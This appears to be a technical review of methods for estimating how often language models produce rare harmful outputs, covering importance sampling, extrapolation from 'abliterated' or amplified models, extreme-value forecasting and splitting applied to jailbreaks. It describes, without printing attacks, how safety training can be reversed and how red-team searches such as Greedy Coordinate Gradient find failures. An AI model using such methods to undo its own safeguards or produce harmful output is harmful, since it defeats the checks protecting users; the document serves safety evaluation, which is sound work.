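Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which draws every token from the original model, as naive sampling does, but stops at intervals to choose which partial answers to continue. It might begin with 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001. At each stop, it sorts them into groups and brings every group to about the same size. If ten unusual beginnings form one group, their total weight is 0.01. The method might turn them into 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.0001, while dropping some members of larger groups and raising the weights of the rest. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished answers that count as failures.

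The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, because each group's total weight stays the same, but good groups make it more precise. Early in an answer, when there is too little text for the judge's score to be very informative, Liu and colleagues group partial answers that have similar internal activations. Later they group them by the judge's score.

On a toxic-story task, the best groupings did as well as naive sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Two other groupings did worse than naive sampling: grouping by the judge's score throughout matched it with only 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many. The true probability was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from about 13 failures in a million naive samples.

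Liu and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Angell and colleagues' method on this task. They don't report its efficiency relative to naive sampling, but the spread of its estimates implies that it was about 0.6 times as efficient, whereas Angell and colleagues found it to be 10 to 20 times as efficient. The difference may come from the model, the prompt or the implementation. In another of their tests, on a disinformation request to Llama-3.1-8B, the model steered to fail more often failed on 2.3% of draws, while the original failed on 2.6%. The steering evidently didn't increase the failure rate, so this test is only weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method.

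Liu and colleagues' own method was more accurate on that request, with an average estimate 14% below the reference. But a failure rate of 2.6% is easy to measure by counting failures, and the average of five naive runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported saving over naive sampling | Rarest events with a usable check |
|---|---|---|---|
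| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Model internals and some failures for tuning | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a good surrogate | About 950 times less computing, for events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Continuations of partial answers and a graded score | No single figure | About 10⁻⁵, in Yang and colleagues' test |
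| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Model internals and a graded score | About 2 times fewer samples | About 10⁻⁵ |

### How many samples reweighting needs

The number of samples depends on how far the proposal is from the ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions it is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal proposal from the actual one:

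D = Σ q*(y) · log(q*(y)/q(y))

To see why, suppose the logarithm in this formula is close to its average for most of the failures that the target typically writes. Each of these failures is then about e^D times less likely under q than under q*. Together they make up nearly all of q*, so they make up only about e^(−D) of q. With far fewer than e^D draws, the tester will probably see none of them. The batch may still contain failures, but they will be ones that the target seldom writes. Their weights will be small, so the estimate will be too low.

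Naive sampling fits this rule. When q is the target itself, every failure is 1/P(J) times as likely under q* as under q, so e^D equals 1/P(J). This is the number of runs needed to expect one failure.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with D, which is a serious problem for long answers because D adds up across tokens. If the proposal diverges from the ideal by an average of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer has D = 10 and needs about 22,000 samples. A 200-token answer has D = 20 and needs about 485 million. Mixing and switching help by limiting how much divergence accumulates, but an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens.

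The rule also has a condition that matters a great deal here. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the full version for rare events. With e^(D+t) samples, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log(q*/q) > D + t/2)

where the probability is over failures drawn from q*. The second term is small only if few of the target's failures are much harder for the proposal to produce than average. In the example with two kinds of failure, half of them are. There e^D is only about 1,600, but the tester needs around a million draws to expect even one failure of the second kind. So a tester who somehow knew D exactly could still stop far too early.

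Even when the condition holds, e^D is only a rough guide. Making the first term 10% requires about 10,000 times e^D samples, though this is a worst-case guarantee and many proposals need far fewer. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance-based estimates can be very different because a few huge weights dominate the variance. In the two-kinds example, the variance-based scale is about 250,000 samples instead of 1,600.

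### When the weights look fine and the estimate is wrong

The usual way to check a weighted estimate is to calculate its effective sample size. For the failures in a batch, this is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 100. If 99 of them have weight 1 and the last has weight 99, the ESS is about 4, and that one failure accounts for half the estimate. The relative error calculated from the batch is roughly 1/√ESS, so an ESS of 4 means an error of about 50%.

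A low effective sample size is a useful warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. On a request about illegal goods, for example, Liu and colleagues' version of the steering method had an average effective sample size of 1, and its average estimate was more than twice the reference value.

A high effective sample size is much less informative. On the toxic-story task, the same method had an effective sample size of 747, which would normally mean a relative error of about 4%. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure, the standard deviation of the estimates was three times the true probability. The two-kinds example shows how this can happen. In nearly every batch, the estimate is too low even though the effective sample size is as high as possible. The effective sample size drops to about 1 only in the rare batch that contains a failure of the second kind.

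Another common check can't help much here. It tests whether the weights of all the answers, including the acceptable ones, average to 1, as they should in the long run. If the missing failures have a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, leaving them out lowers the average by only that much, which is too little to notice.

In fact, no calculation on the batch can solve this problem. Suppose the target writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal writes it once in a million. A thousand draws from the proposal will contain no such answer 99.9% of the time. Now compare a judge that would call these answers failures with one that wouldn't. In those batches, both judges give the same labels, so the weights, the effective sample size and the estimate are all identical. But P(J) differs by 10⁻⁴. **A batch can't reveal whether the answers missing from it are failures.**

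Liu and colleagues produced a version of this problem by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score was at least 3. The steering method's error rose from 3% to 58%, with an estimated probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ against a reference of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely generated milder ones. The best weighted ensemble versions stayed within about 2% of the reference because they sample from the original model and allocate some samples to every group of beginnings.

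A tester can look for missed failures by sampling from several proposals, each altered in a different way. If one of them produces a new kind of failure, the earlier estimate was too low. If none does, they may all be missing the same failures.

Drawing a fixed share of complete answers from the original model gives a firmer guarantee. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, provided the tester calculates the weights from the combined distribution. (Angell and colleagues' mixing doesn't have this property because it blends the models at every token.) If a particular kind of failure then never appears in n draws, its probability under the original model is below about 30/n with 95% confidence. For n = 1,000, that is 3%, the same bound that the 100 answers from the original model would give alone. To show that an unseen kind of failure has a probability below one in a million, the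 tester would need about three million answers from the original model, as many as naive sampling requires.

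## Extrapolating from settings where failures are common

Reweighting is unreliable when the altered model rarely produces the original model's failures, but extrapolation doesn't need the two sets of failures to match. The tester measures the failure rate where failures are common and works out how it changes as the setting moves toward the one of interest. The tester then assumes that the trend continues to where failures are too rare to count, and most of the possible errors come from this assumption.

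### A path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, create settings where failures are common by blending Qwen 3 4B, the model whose failure rate they want to know, with an "abliterated" copy, which seldom refuses because its refusal direction has been removed. Their method, logit-path extrapolation, runs both models on the same text, takes a weighted average of their logits (the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities) and draws the next token from the result. A weight of 1 on the original model gives Qwen 3 4B itself, and a weight of 0 gives the abliterated copy.

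As the weight on the original rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls along a nearly straight line, except where the rate is close to 1. Suppose the blend complies with a harmful request 30% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and 3% of the time at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in weight, so extending the line to a weight of 1 gives a rate of about 0.1%.

For any two candidate tokens, the log of the ratio of their probabilities changes exactly linearly with the weight, which partly explains the straight line. If one early token mostly decides whether the model complies, the log of a small compliance rate should also change almost linearly. But this is not guaranteed for whole answers, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the pattern may not hold in other settings.

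Their procedure starts at a weight of 0.95 and moves toward the abliterated copy in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half comply. It then moves back toward the original model, drawing batches of 13 to 100 answers, and stops at the first batch with no compliant answer. Finally, it fits a line to the logs of the compliance rates it has collected.

This stopping rule probably makes the estimates too high. If the true rate at some weight is 0.3%, a batch of 100 contains no compliant answer 74% of the time, and the fit then leaves that point out. If the batch does contain one, the measured rate is at least 1%, more than three times the true rate. These inflated points are nearest the original model, so they raise the end of the line that matters most for the estimate. Including the zero counts in the fit would avoid much of this bias.

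### What the HarmBench test measured

Pernice and Aranguri used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They kept the requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 answers, then split these into two groups according to whether it complied at least once in 100,000 answers. They scored each method by how well its estimates separated the two groups. Logit-path extrapolation did as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

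The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the group that sometimes fails gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one from the group that never does. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change the score. **The saving of up to 30 times therefore applies to ranking requests, and is only weak evidence that each estimated probability is accurate.** This supports using the method to decide which requests need more testing, but gives little support for reporting that a particular request fails three times in 100,000.

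The two groups also depend on a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and a single false alarm in 100,000 answers can put a request in the wrong group.

Logit-path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the abliterated copy itself as the proposal. Angell and colleagues tune the strength of their steering and keep the proposal close to the original model, so the test doesn't show that extrapolation is better than their method.

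Reichherzer and colleagues provide better evidence about individual probabilities. On code-writing tasks, they fitted lines to failure rates at four points along a similar path, with 256 labelled outputs at each point. For 32 failure rates that they could also measure by counting, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.1.

### Getting the line from one batch

Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, ALE, needs only one labelled batch. It is for a developer who has trained a model to stop failing in some way and wants to know how often the versions before and after training still fail. The developer doesn't need a separate unsafe model, because the difference between the two versions shows which direction to push. At each step, ALE computes

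log p_α(token) = log p_before(token) + α · [log p_before(token) − log p_after(token)] − log Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the version after training, and 0 gives the version before. Positive values go past the earlier version, in the direction opposite to training, and failures become common.

The failure rate can't rise above 1, so it levels off at high α. A batch drawn there would contain many failures, but the slope would be too shallow to describe the trend at lower α. The tester wants a value of α just below the point where the rate levels off, and ALE searches for it without labelling anything.

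It does this by drawing a small batch, typically 128 outputs, at each of a range of values of α and estimating D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the amplified model from the version before training. This takes only token probabilities. To see how D could reveal anything about failures, suppose amplification changed how often the model fails but not what its failures or its acceptable outputs look like. Then

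D = P · log(P/q) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

where q is the failure rate before training and P is the rate at the chosen α. As P approaches 1, D levels off at −log q. A plateau at 9.2 would mean that q is 10⁻⁴, and each lower value of D would then correspond to some P.

In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model writes. This raises the plateau, which makes the implied q too low. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the resulting curve only to find a stretch where log P seems to rise steadily, and draw the labelled batch at the upper end of that stretch. If there is no such stretch, they use looser rules.

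The labelled batch gives the failure rate at that α, and it also gives the slope. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failing outputs, P(α) = Σ p_α(y) over y in J. Differentiating and dividing by P(α) gives

d log P / dα = Σ [p_α(y) / P(α)] · d log p_α(y) / dα

with the sum again over J. The term in square brackets is the share of all failures that are exactly y, so the right-hand side is an average over failures. **The slope of the log failure rate is the average, over failing outputs, of how quickly each one's log-probability changes with α.** That rate of change is called the output's score. For each token in the output, ALE takes the difference in log-probability between the two versions and subtracts the average difference over all the tokens the amplified model might have written there. Adding these up gives the score, and the sampling has already produced every number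 required.

The identity is exact at the α where the tester draws the batch, but extending the line from there to 0 and −1 requires an assumption.

### A worked example

In the secret-token example from earlier, the scan picked α = 4.5. A batch of 1,024 completions there contained 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. Suppose their average score is 1.6, a round number chosen for illustration. The estimates are then

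before training: 0.121 · e^(−4.5 × 1.6) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵

after training: 0.121 · e^(−5.5 × 1.6) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

so training made the failure about five times rarer.

Counting 124 failures leaves a relative error of only about 8%. An error in the slope matters more because the calculation multiplies the slope by the distance to the target, so an error of 0.1 changes the second estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.045, which adds about 28% to the uncertainty.

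The line may also bend. If its curvature is never more than C in either direction, bending over a distance Δ changes the log of the estimate by at most CΔ²/2. With C = 0.1 and Δ = 5.5, that is a factor of up to 4.5. We can estimate the curvature at α = 4.5 from the batch, but not over the rest of the path, so ALE provides an estimate but no upper bound.

Reichherzer and colleagues derive an expression for the curvature that helps explain whether the line ends up too low or too high. One part is positive and grows as the scores of the sampled failures vary more. When they vary widely, failures that respond weakly to α make up a small share of the amplified batch but a growing share closer to the target, so the true curve flattens out and the line ends up too low. The other part is negative and includes the levelling off near a failure rate of 1. If it dominates, the measured slope is too shallow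 and the line ends up too high.

### How accurate ALE is

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, using versions of Qwen3-8B. Twenty-nine of the rates came from short expressions like the one above, and 12 came from complete functions in CWEval, a benchmark for secure code. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate in 37 of the 41 cases, and was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. They included only rates with at least five failures in the direct count. A count of five is consistent with an expected number from 1.6 to 11.7, so the check on the rarest failures is only precise to about a factor of three.

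The result excludes one pair of model versions because ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of a batch fails, and 698 of 1,024 outputs failed at the α ALE chose for that pair. Without this rule, ALE would have overestimated the pair's two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after drawing the direct counts for that pair. The rule is sensible, but without it ALE would have had 37 successes out of 43.

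The choice of α matters a lot. When the batch was drawn one unit higher, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. When it was drawn two units lower, 29 of the 35 rates had estimates within a factor of three, and four had no estimate. A stricter version of the selection, which gives an estimate only if it finds both a clear plateau and a steady stretch, produced estimates for 30 of the 35 rates, all within a factor of three.

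ALE saves more labelling than computing. On the short expressions, it used about 14,000 labelled outputs, compared with 56,000 for importance sampling with a labelled pilot, but the unlabelled scan brought ALE's total outputs to 50,000. The saving is therefore much larger when people judge the outputs than when a parser does.

### When extrapolation beats reweighting

The batch used to compute ALE's line can also provide an importance-sampling estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues report both estimates, along with one from importance sampling at a separately tuned point on the same path. The table shows six of the 12 CWEval rates, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two match. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program, ignoring spacing, also appeared among the amplified failures.

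| Task and version | Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting from a tuned point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, after training | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| YAML conversion, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| YAML conversion, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login tokens, after training | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
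| Encryption, before training | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, after training | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Across all 12 rates, extrapolation was the most accurate on the five with coverage of 82% or less, and one of the reweighted estimates was the most accurate on the seven with coverage of 90% or more. This makes sense because reweighting depends on coverage but, unlike extrapolation, doesn't need the line to be straight.

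The two methods differ most strikingly on the encryption task, where the ratio is 1.31 for extrapolation and 0.013 for reweighting. But the same line from the same batch overestimated the rate before training by a factor of five, even though that version is closer to the batch. The two estimates imply that the line had a slope of 4.8. In the direct counts, the log rate fell with an average slope of 7.6 from the batch to the version before training, and 3.5 from there to the trained version. The line was therefore too shallow over the first stretch and too steep over the second, and the 1.31 is partly luck because these errors nearly cancelled at the trained version.

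Extrapolation was also inaccurate on the YAML task. The 13 failures counted directly at steps 8 and 9 were the uncaught loading errors described earlier. Training had taught the model to use the safe loader, which doesn't prevent these errors, and their counted rate hardly changed between the two steps. But ALE's estimate fell from 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ at step 8, which happened to be near the counted rate, to about 10⁻⁵ at step 9, which was far below it.

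ALE's estimate at step 8 looks worse if the tester only cares about failures that run an attacker's code. None occurred in the 50,000 runs counted directly, which puts the rate below 6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, so ALE's estimate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ was probably too high.

A tester can't use coverage to choose an estimate, because calculating it requires the direct counts that these methods are supposed to replace. A large gap between the extrapolated and reweighted estimates is a useful warning, but a smaller gap is not very reassuring. At YAML step 9, the two differed by only a factor of three, and both were at least eight times too low.

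All of this evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. ALE also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model, and training must have changed how often the failure occurs.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Much of a deployed model's risk may come from a few unusual queries that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query x, they use the probability p(x) that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which carries information even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They convert it to a score

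ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries. If the i-th highest of m scores is ψᵢ, then roughly i/(m + 1) of all queries should score at least that high. They fit a line to the log of this share against ψ, using only the ten highest scores, and extend it to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n queries.

This amounts to assuming that −log p, where p is the riskiest query's probability of failure, shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, among 100 queries and e⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, among 1,000. Each tenfold increase halves the exponent, so the forecast for p is 0.7% among 10,000 queries and 8% among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

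The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting the Gumbel here, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

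Their main test used questions meant to elicit instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their two base models (the versions before safety training). The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line's.

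In these tests, p(x) was the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions. This can be calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling or a judge, but it leaves out the same instructions worded differently. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers per query and looking for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. This problem was easier because it involved at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure from a few hundred answers.

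θ is the average of p(x) over all queries, so it differs from the riskiest query's probability. The forecast quantity most closely related to θ is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one answer. For independent queries, this chance is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ on average. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this chance were typically off by a factor of about 20.

In all of these experiments, the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked that. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. If attackers change their wording once they learn what works, or people start using the model for something new, the line will be based on queries unlike those the model now receives.

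### Testing on queries held back

Angell and colleagues' importance sampling offers a replacement for the fixed sentence, since it estimates how often a judge would call the answers to a query harmful. They tested whether these estimates predict the risk from new queries, using the Grok-3 rewordings described earlier, 7,725 in all. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

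1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries exceed τ, then 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions agreed well with the results on the held-back queries.

This test was fairly easy because, with 25 rewordings of each request and a random split, nearly every held-back query had another wording of the same request in the evaluation set. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but they may not carry over to new requests. Angell and colleagues also didn't fit a tail, so for any τ above the highest value in the evaluation set, the predicted chance is exactly zero however many queries arrive. Combining their estimates with Jones and colleagues' line would remove that limit, but would require assuming that the line holds.

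### What the test set leaves out

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the errors in Jones and colleagues' forecast come from. Some come from noise in fitting a line to ten random scores. With the usual way of placing the points, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. The forecast is also too high if the true curve bends so that scores grow more slowly than the line, and too low if it bends so that they grow faster.

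The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of query. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, 0.32% of queries were attacks optimized against the model. A test of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 queries has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low even if the ten points fit the line perfectly.

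They built that experiment to produce the problem, but their forecasts were also too low on real data. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

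A better forecasting method can't fix this if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible. The training requires a large sample that already includes the rare kinds of query, and they tested the result only on kinds that the model had trained on. The method therefore gives no assurance about kinds of query that nobody has collected.

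## Weighting tests toward inputs likely to fail

A forecast based on ordinary queries can't account for a kind of query that never appeared in the test. To find such queries, a tester can use adversarially weighted testing, which leaves the model unchanged. The tester picks inputs that are likely to make the model fail, then uses importance weights to correct for this selection.

### Turning a search into an estimate

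The tester draws inputs from a proposal q, adds up the weights p/q of those that fail, and divides the total by the number of inputs drawn. This is the same calculation as for amplified models, with inputs in place of answers.

Suppose a trick question always makes the model fail. Users send it once in 10 million requests, and a search tool produces it once in 100 attempts, so its weight is 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. If the tool produces it 10 times in 1,000 attempts, the question adds 10 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷ to the estimated failure probability, which matches its share of ordinary requests.

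Wu and Hilton point out that any method of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) can produce an estimate like this if someone can calculate p/q for the inputs it finds. For most red-teaming methods, nobody can calculate this ratio.

The denominator of the ratio is the probability that the search would produce this exact input. Someone who refined a prompt by hand doesn't know that probability. It is also hard to determine for an automated attacker that writes many drafts and submits only the most promising one.

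The numerator of the ratio is the probability that a user would send the same input, which is tiny for almost any text. If each token of a 100-token request has a 5% chance given the tokens before it, the whole request has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is too small to measure from any log of past traffic.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff in which automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but gives no estimate of how probable they are. If 50 of a red team's 1,000 attempts succeed, the failure probability θ could be 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹².

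There is a way to avoid calculating p. The tester draws inputs from ordinary traffic, keeps each one with a probability a(x) that is higher for suspicious inputs, and runs the model only on those kept. If A is the average of a(x) over all traffic, then q(x) = p(x)·a(x)/A, and the weight is

p(x)/q(x) = A/a(x)

The unknown p(x) cancels out of the weight. If the filter keeps one input in 1,000 overall and keeps a particular input half the time, that input's weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

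However, the filter can only select from inputs already in the traffic. At θ = 10⁻⁶, collecting about 100 failures requires at least 10⁸ ordinary inputs, though the model might need to run on only 10⁵ of them. Filtering therefore works well when scoring an input takes much less work than running the model and judging the result.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used this kind of filter to test agents that drive a simulated car or control a simulated humanoid. They found that naive sampling could miss an agent's failures entirely, in some cases even when it used as much compute as the agent's training.

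Their filter is a neural network that predicts from the starting situation whether the agent will fail. A strong agent fails too rarely to provide training examples, so they trained the network on the failures of weaker agents, hoping that the strong agent fails in similar situations.

A predictor like this helps more with finding a failure than with estimating how often failures happen. To find one failure, a tester can try only the situations with the highest predicted risk. An estimate also has to include failures in situations with low predicted risk, and each of those failures has a large weight. If the strong agent fails in a way that the weaker agents didn't, the filter may discard nearly every example of that failure.

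The filter also should not be too selective when the same input fails only some of the time. If g(x) is the chance that input x fails, the variance of the estimate depends on Σ p(x)²·g(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)·√g(x). So an input that fails 1% of the time should be kept a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

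*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which requires a score s(x) for how close the network came to failing, rather than a predictor. The network fails when s(x) ≥ 0.

The tester draws 10,000 inputs from p, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and uses the lowest score among them as a threshold. The tester copies these inputs until there are 10,000 again, then makes many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes its score below the threshold. The rule for accepting changes also keeps inputs in the proportions they have under p. The result is 10,000 varied inputs, all in the top tenth. Repeating the procedure gives the top hundredth, then the top thousandth, and so on until failures are common. If 30% of the inputs fail after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3,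 or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

In general, for rising thresholds L₁, L₂, … that end at 0, with L₀ = −∞,

P(s ≥ 0) = Π P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Splitting needs only three more rounds for an event a thousand times rarer. *SCARCE* (2026), which applies splitting to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), contrasts this slow growth in rounds with importance sampling, which requires someone to design a good proposal distribution for each new problem.

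Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that the network might violate. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Naive sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs found no violations of the eight rarest, while splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for naive sampling.

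But each round in those 3 seconds made 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 inputs, which required ten million network evaluations. That many evaluations is practical with a tiny network and a formula for the score, but not with a large language model and a paid judge.

This method's rounds would go on forever if failure were impossible, so it stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A zero doesn't show that the true probability is below the minimum, because the method moves toward inputs with higher scores and can miss a failure surrounded by inputs with low scores.

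Splitting is harder with text because there is no obvious way to make a small change to a prompt, and because p is unknown. Eshra and colleagues avoid both problems by defining their own prompt distribution. They draw a short list of random numbers and use a fixed rule to convert it into a string of tokens from a helper model's vocabulary. A small change to the numbers then tends to change only some of the tokens.

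The rule needs nothing from the model under test, so the researchers could apply splitting to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers on all of these models, and of repetitive answers on the open-weight ones, with as few as 200 evaluations. Both behaviours have graded scores that a program can calculate.

But users don't type prompts like these, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the choice of helper model. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under a common standard and do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

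### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton also invented their input distributions, but made them simple enough that they could measure the true probabilities by counting. They used three small transformers (the standard design for language models), with one, two and four layers. A "failure" is an input that makes a chosen target token the model's most probable next token, so the judge makes no errors.

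In each of the eight input distributions, the random tokens are independent of each other. One distribution consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of English words in random order, and a third of pieces of Python code ending in a colon. A fourth begins "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in random capitals and punctuation.

For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure how often each token ranked first. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each estimation method to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, naive sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁷ even once.

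The "true" probabilities are less certain for the rarest tokens. A token with a measured probability just above 10⁻⁹ came up only five times in the 4.3 billion runs, so its real probability could easily differ from the measured one by a factor of two.

### Changing one position at a time: ITGIS

Wu and Hilton's first search method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), learns which tokens at each position tend to raise the target's logit.

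It begins with a batch of 256 inputs drawn from p. For each input, it calculates the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much the logit would rise or fall if any one token were replaced by any other. Averaging over the batch gives every token t a score sᵢ(t) at every position i. The method then makes high-scoring tokens more common:

qᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(t) · exp(sᵢ(t)/T)

The temperature T controls how much the scores matter. At T = 1, if one token scores 2.3 higher than another, the ratio of its frequency to the other's increases tenfold.

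The next batch comes from the new distribution, and its gradients update the scores through a moving average. This continues for 256 batches. Because the positions are independent under both p and q, the weight of an input is the product of pᵢ/qᵢ over its positions. Each batch gives a weighted estimate, and the final estimate is their average.

ITGIS works poorly when the output depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose the target appears only if the last two tokens match, and each is one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. The true probability is 10⁻³, spread over 1,000 matching pairs. Because q draws each position independently, it cannot favour all the matching pairs at once. If q stays uniform, it is no better than naive sampling. If q instead puts 90% on the same token A in both positions, 81% of draws produce the target, but almost always with the pair AA. Each AA draw has a weight of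 about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is usually about 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the true value.

### Walking through whole inputs: MHIS

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this problem by scoring the whole input. If M(x) is the target's logit on input x, the proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

Nobody can sample from this directly, so MHIS takes a random walk that visits inputs in the right proportions in the long run. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token that is likely to raise the logit, and accepts the new input x′ with probability

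min(1, [q(x′)·φ(x | x′)] / [q(x)·φ(x′ | x)])

Here φ(x′ | x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x. Including it corrects for the gradient making some suggestions more likely than others. To build the MHIS estimator, Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a red-teaming algorithm for writing jailbreaks.

They ran 32 walks at once from random starting points. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk, to let it move away from its starting point, and used the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs.

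The weight of an input is Z · exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M/T) over ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same walks, as 1 divided by the average of exp(−M/T). Combining these gives

estimate = Σ_failures exp(−M/T) / Σ_all exp(−M/T)

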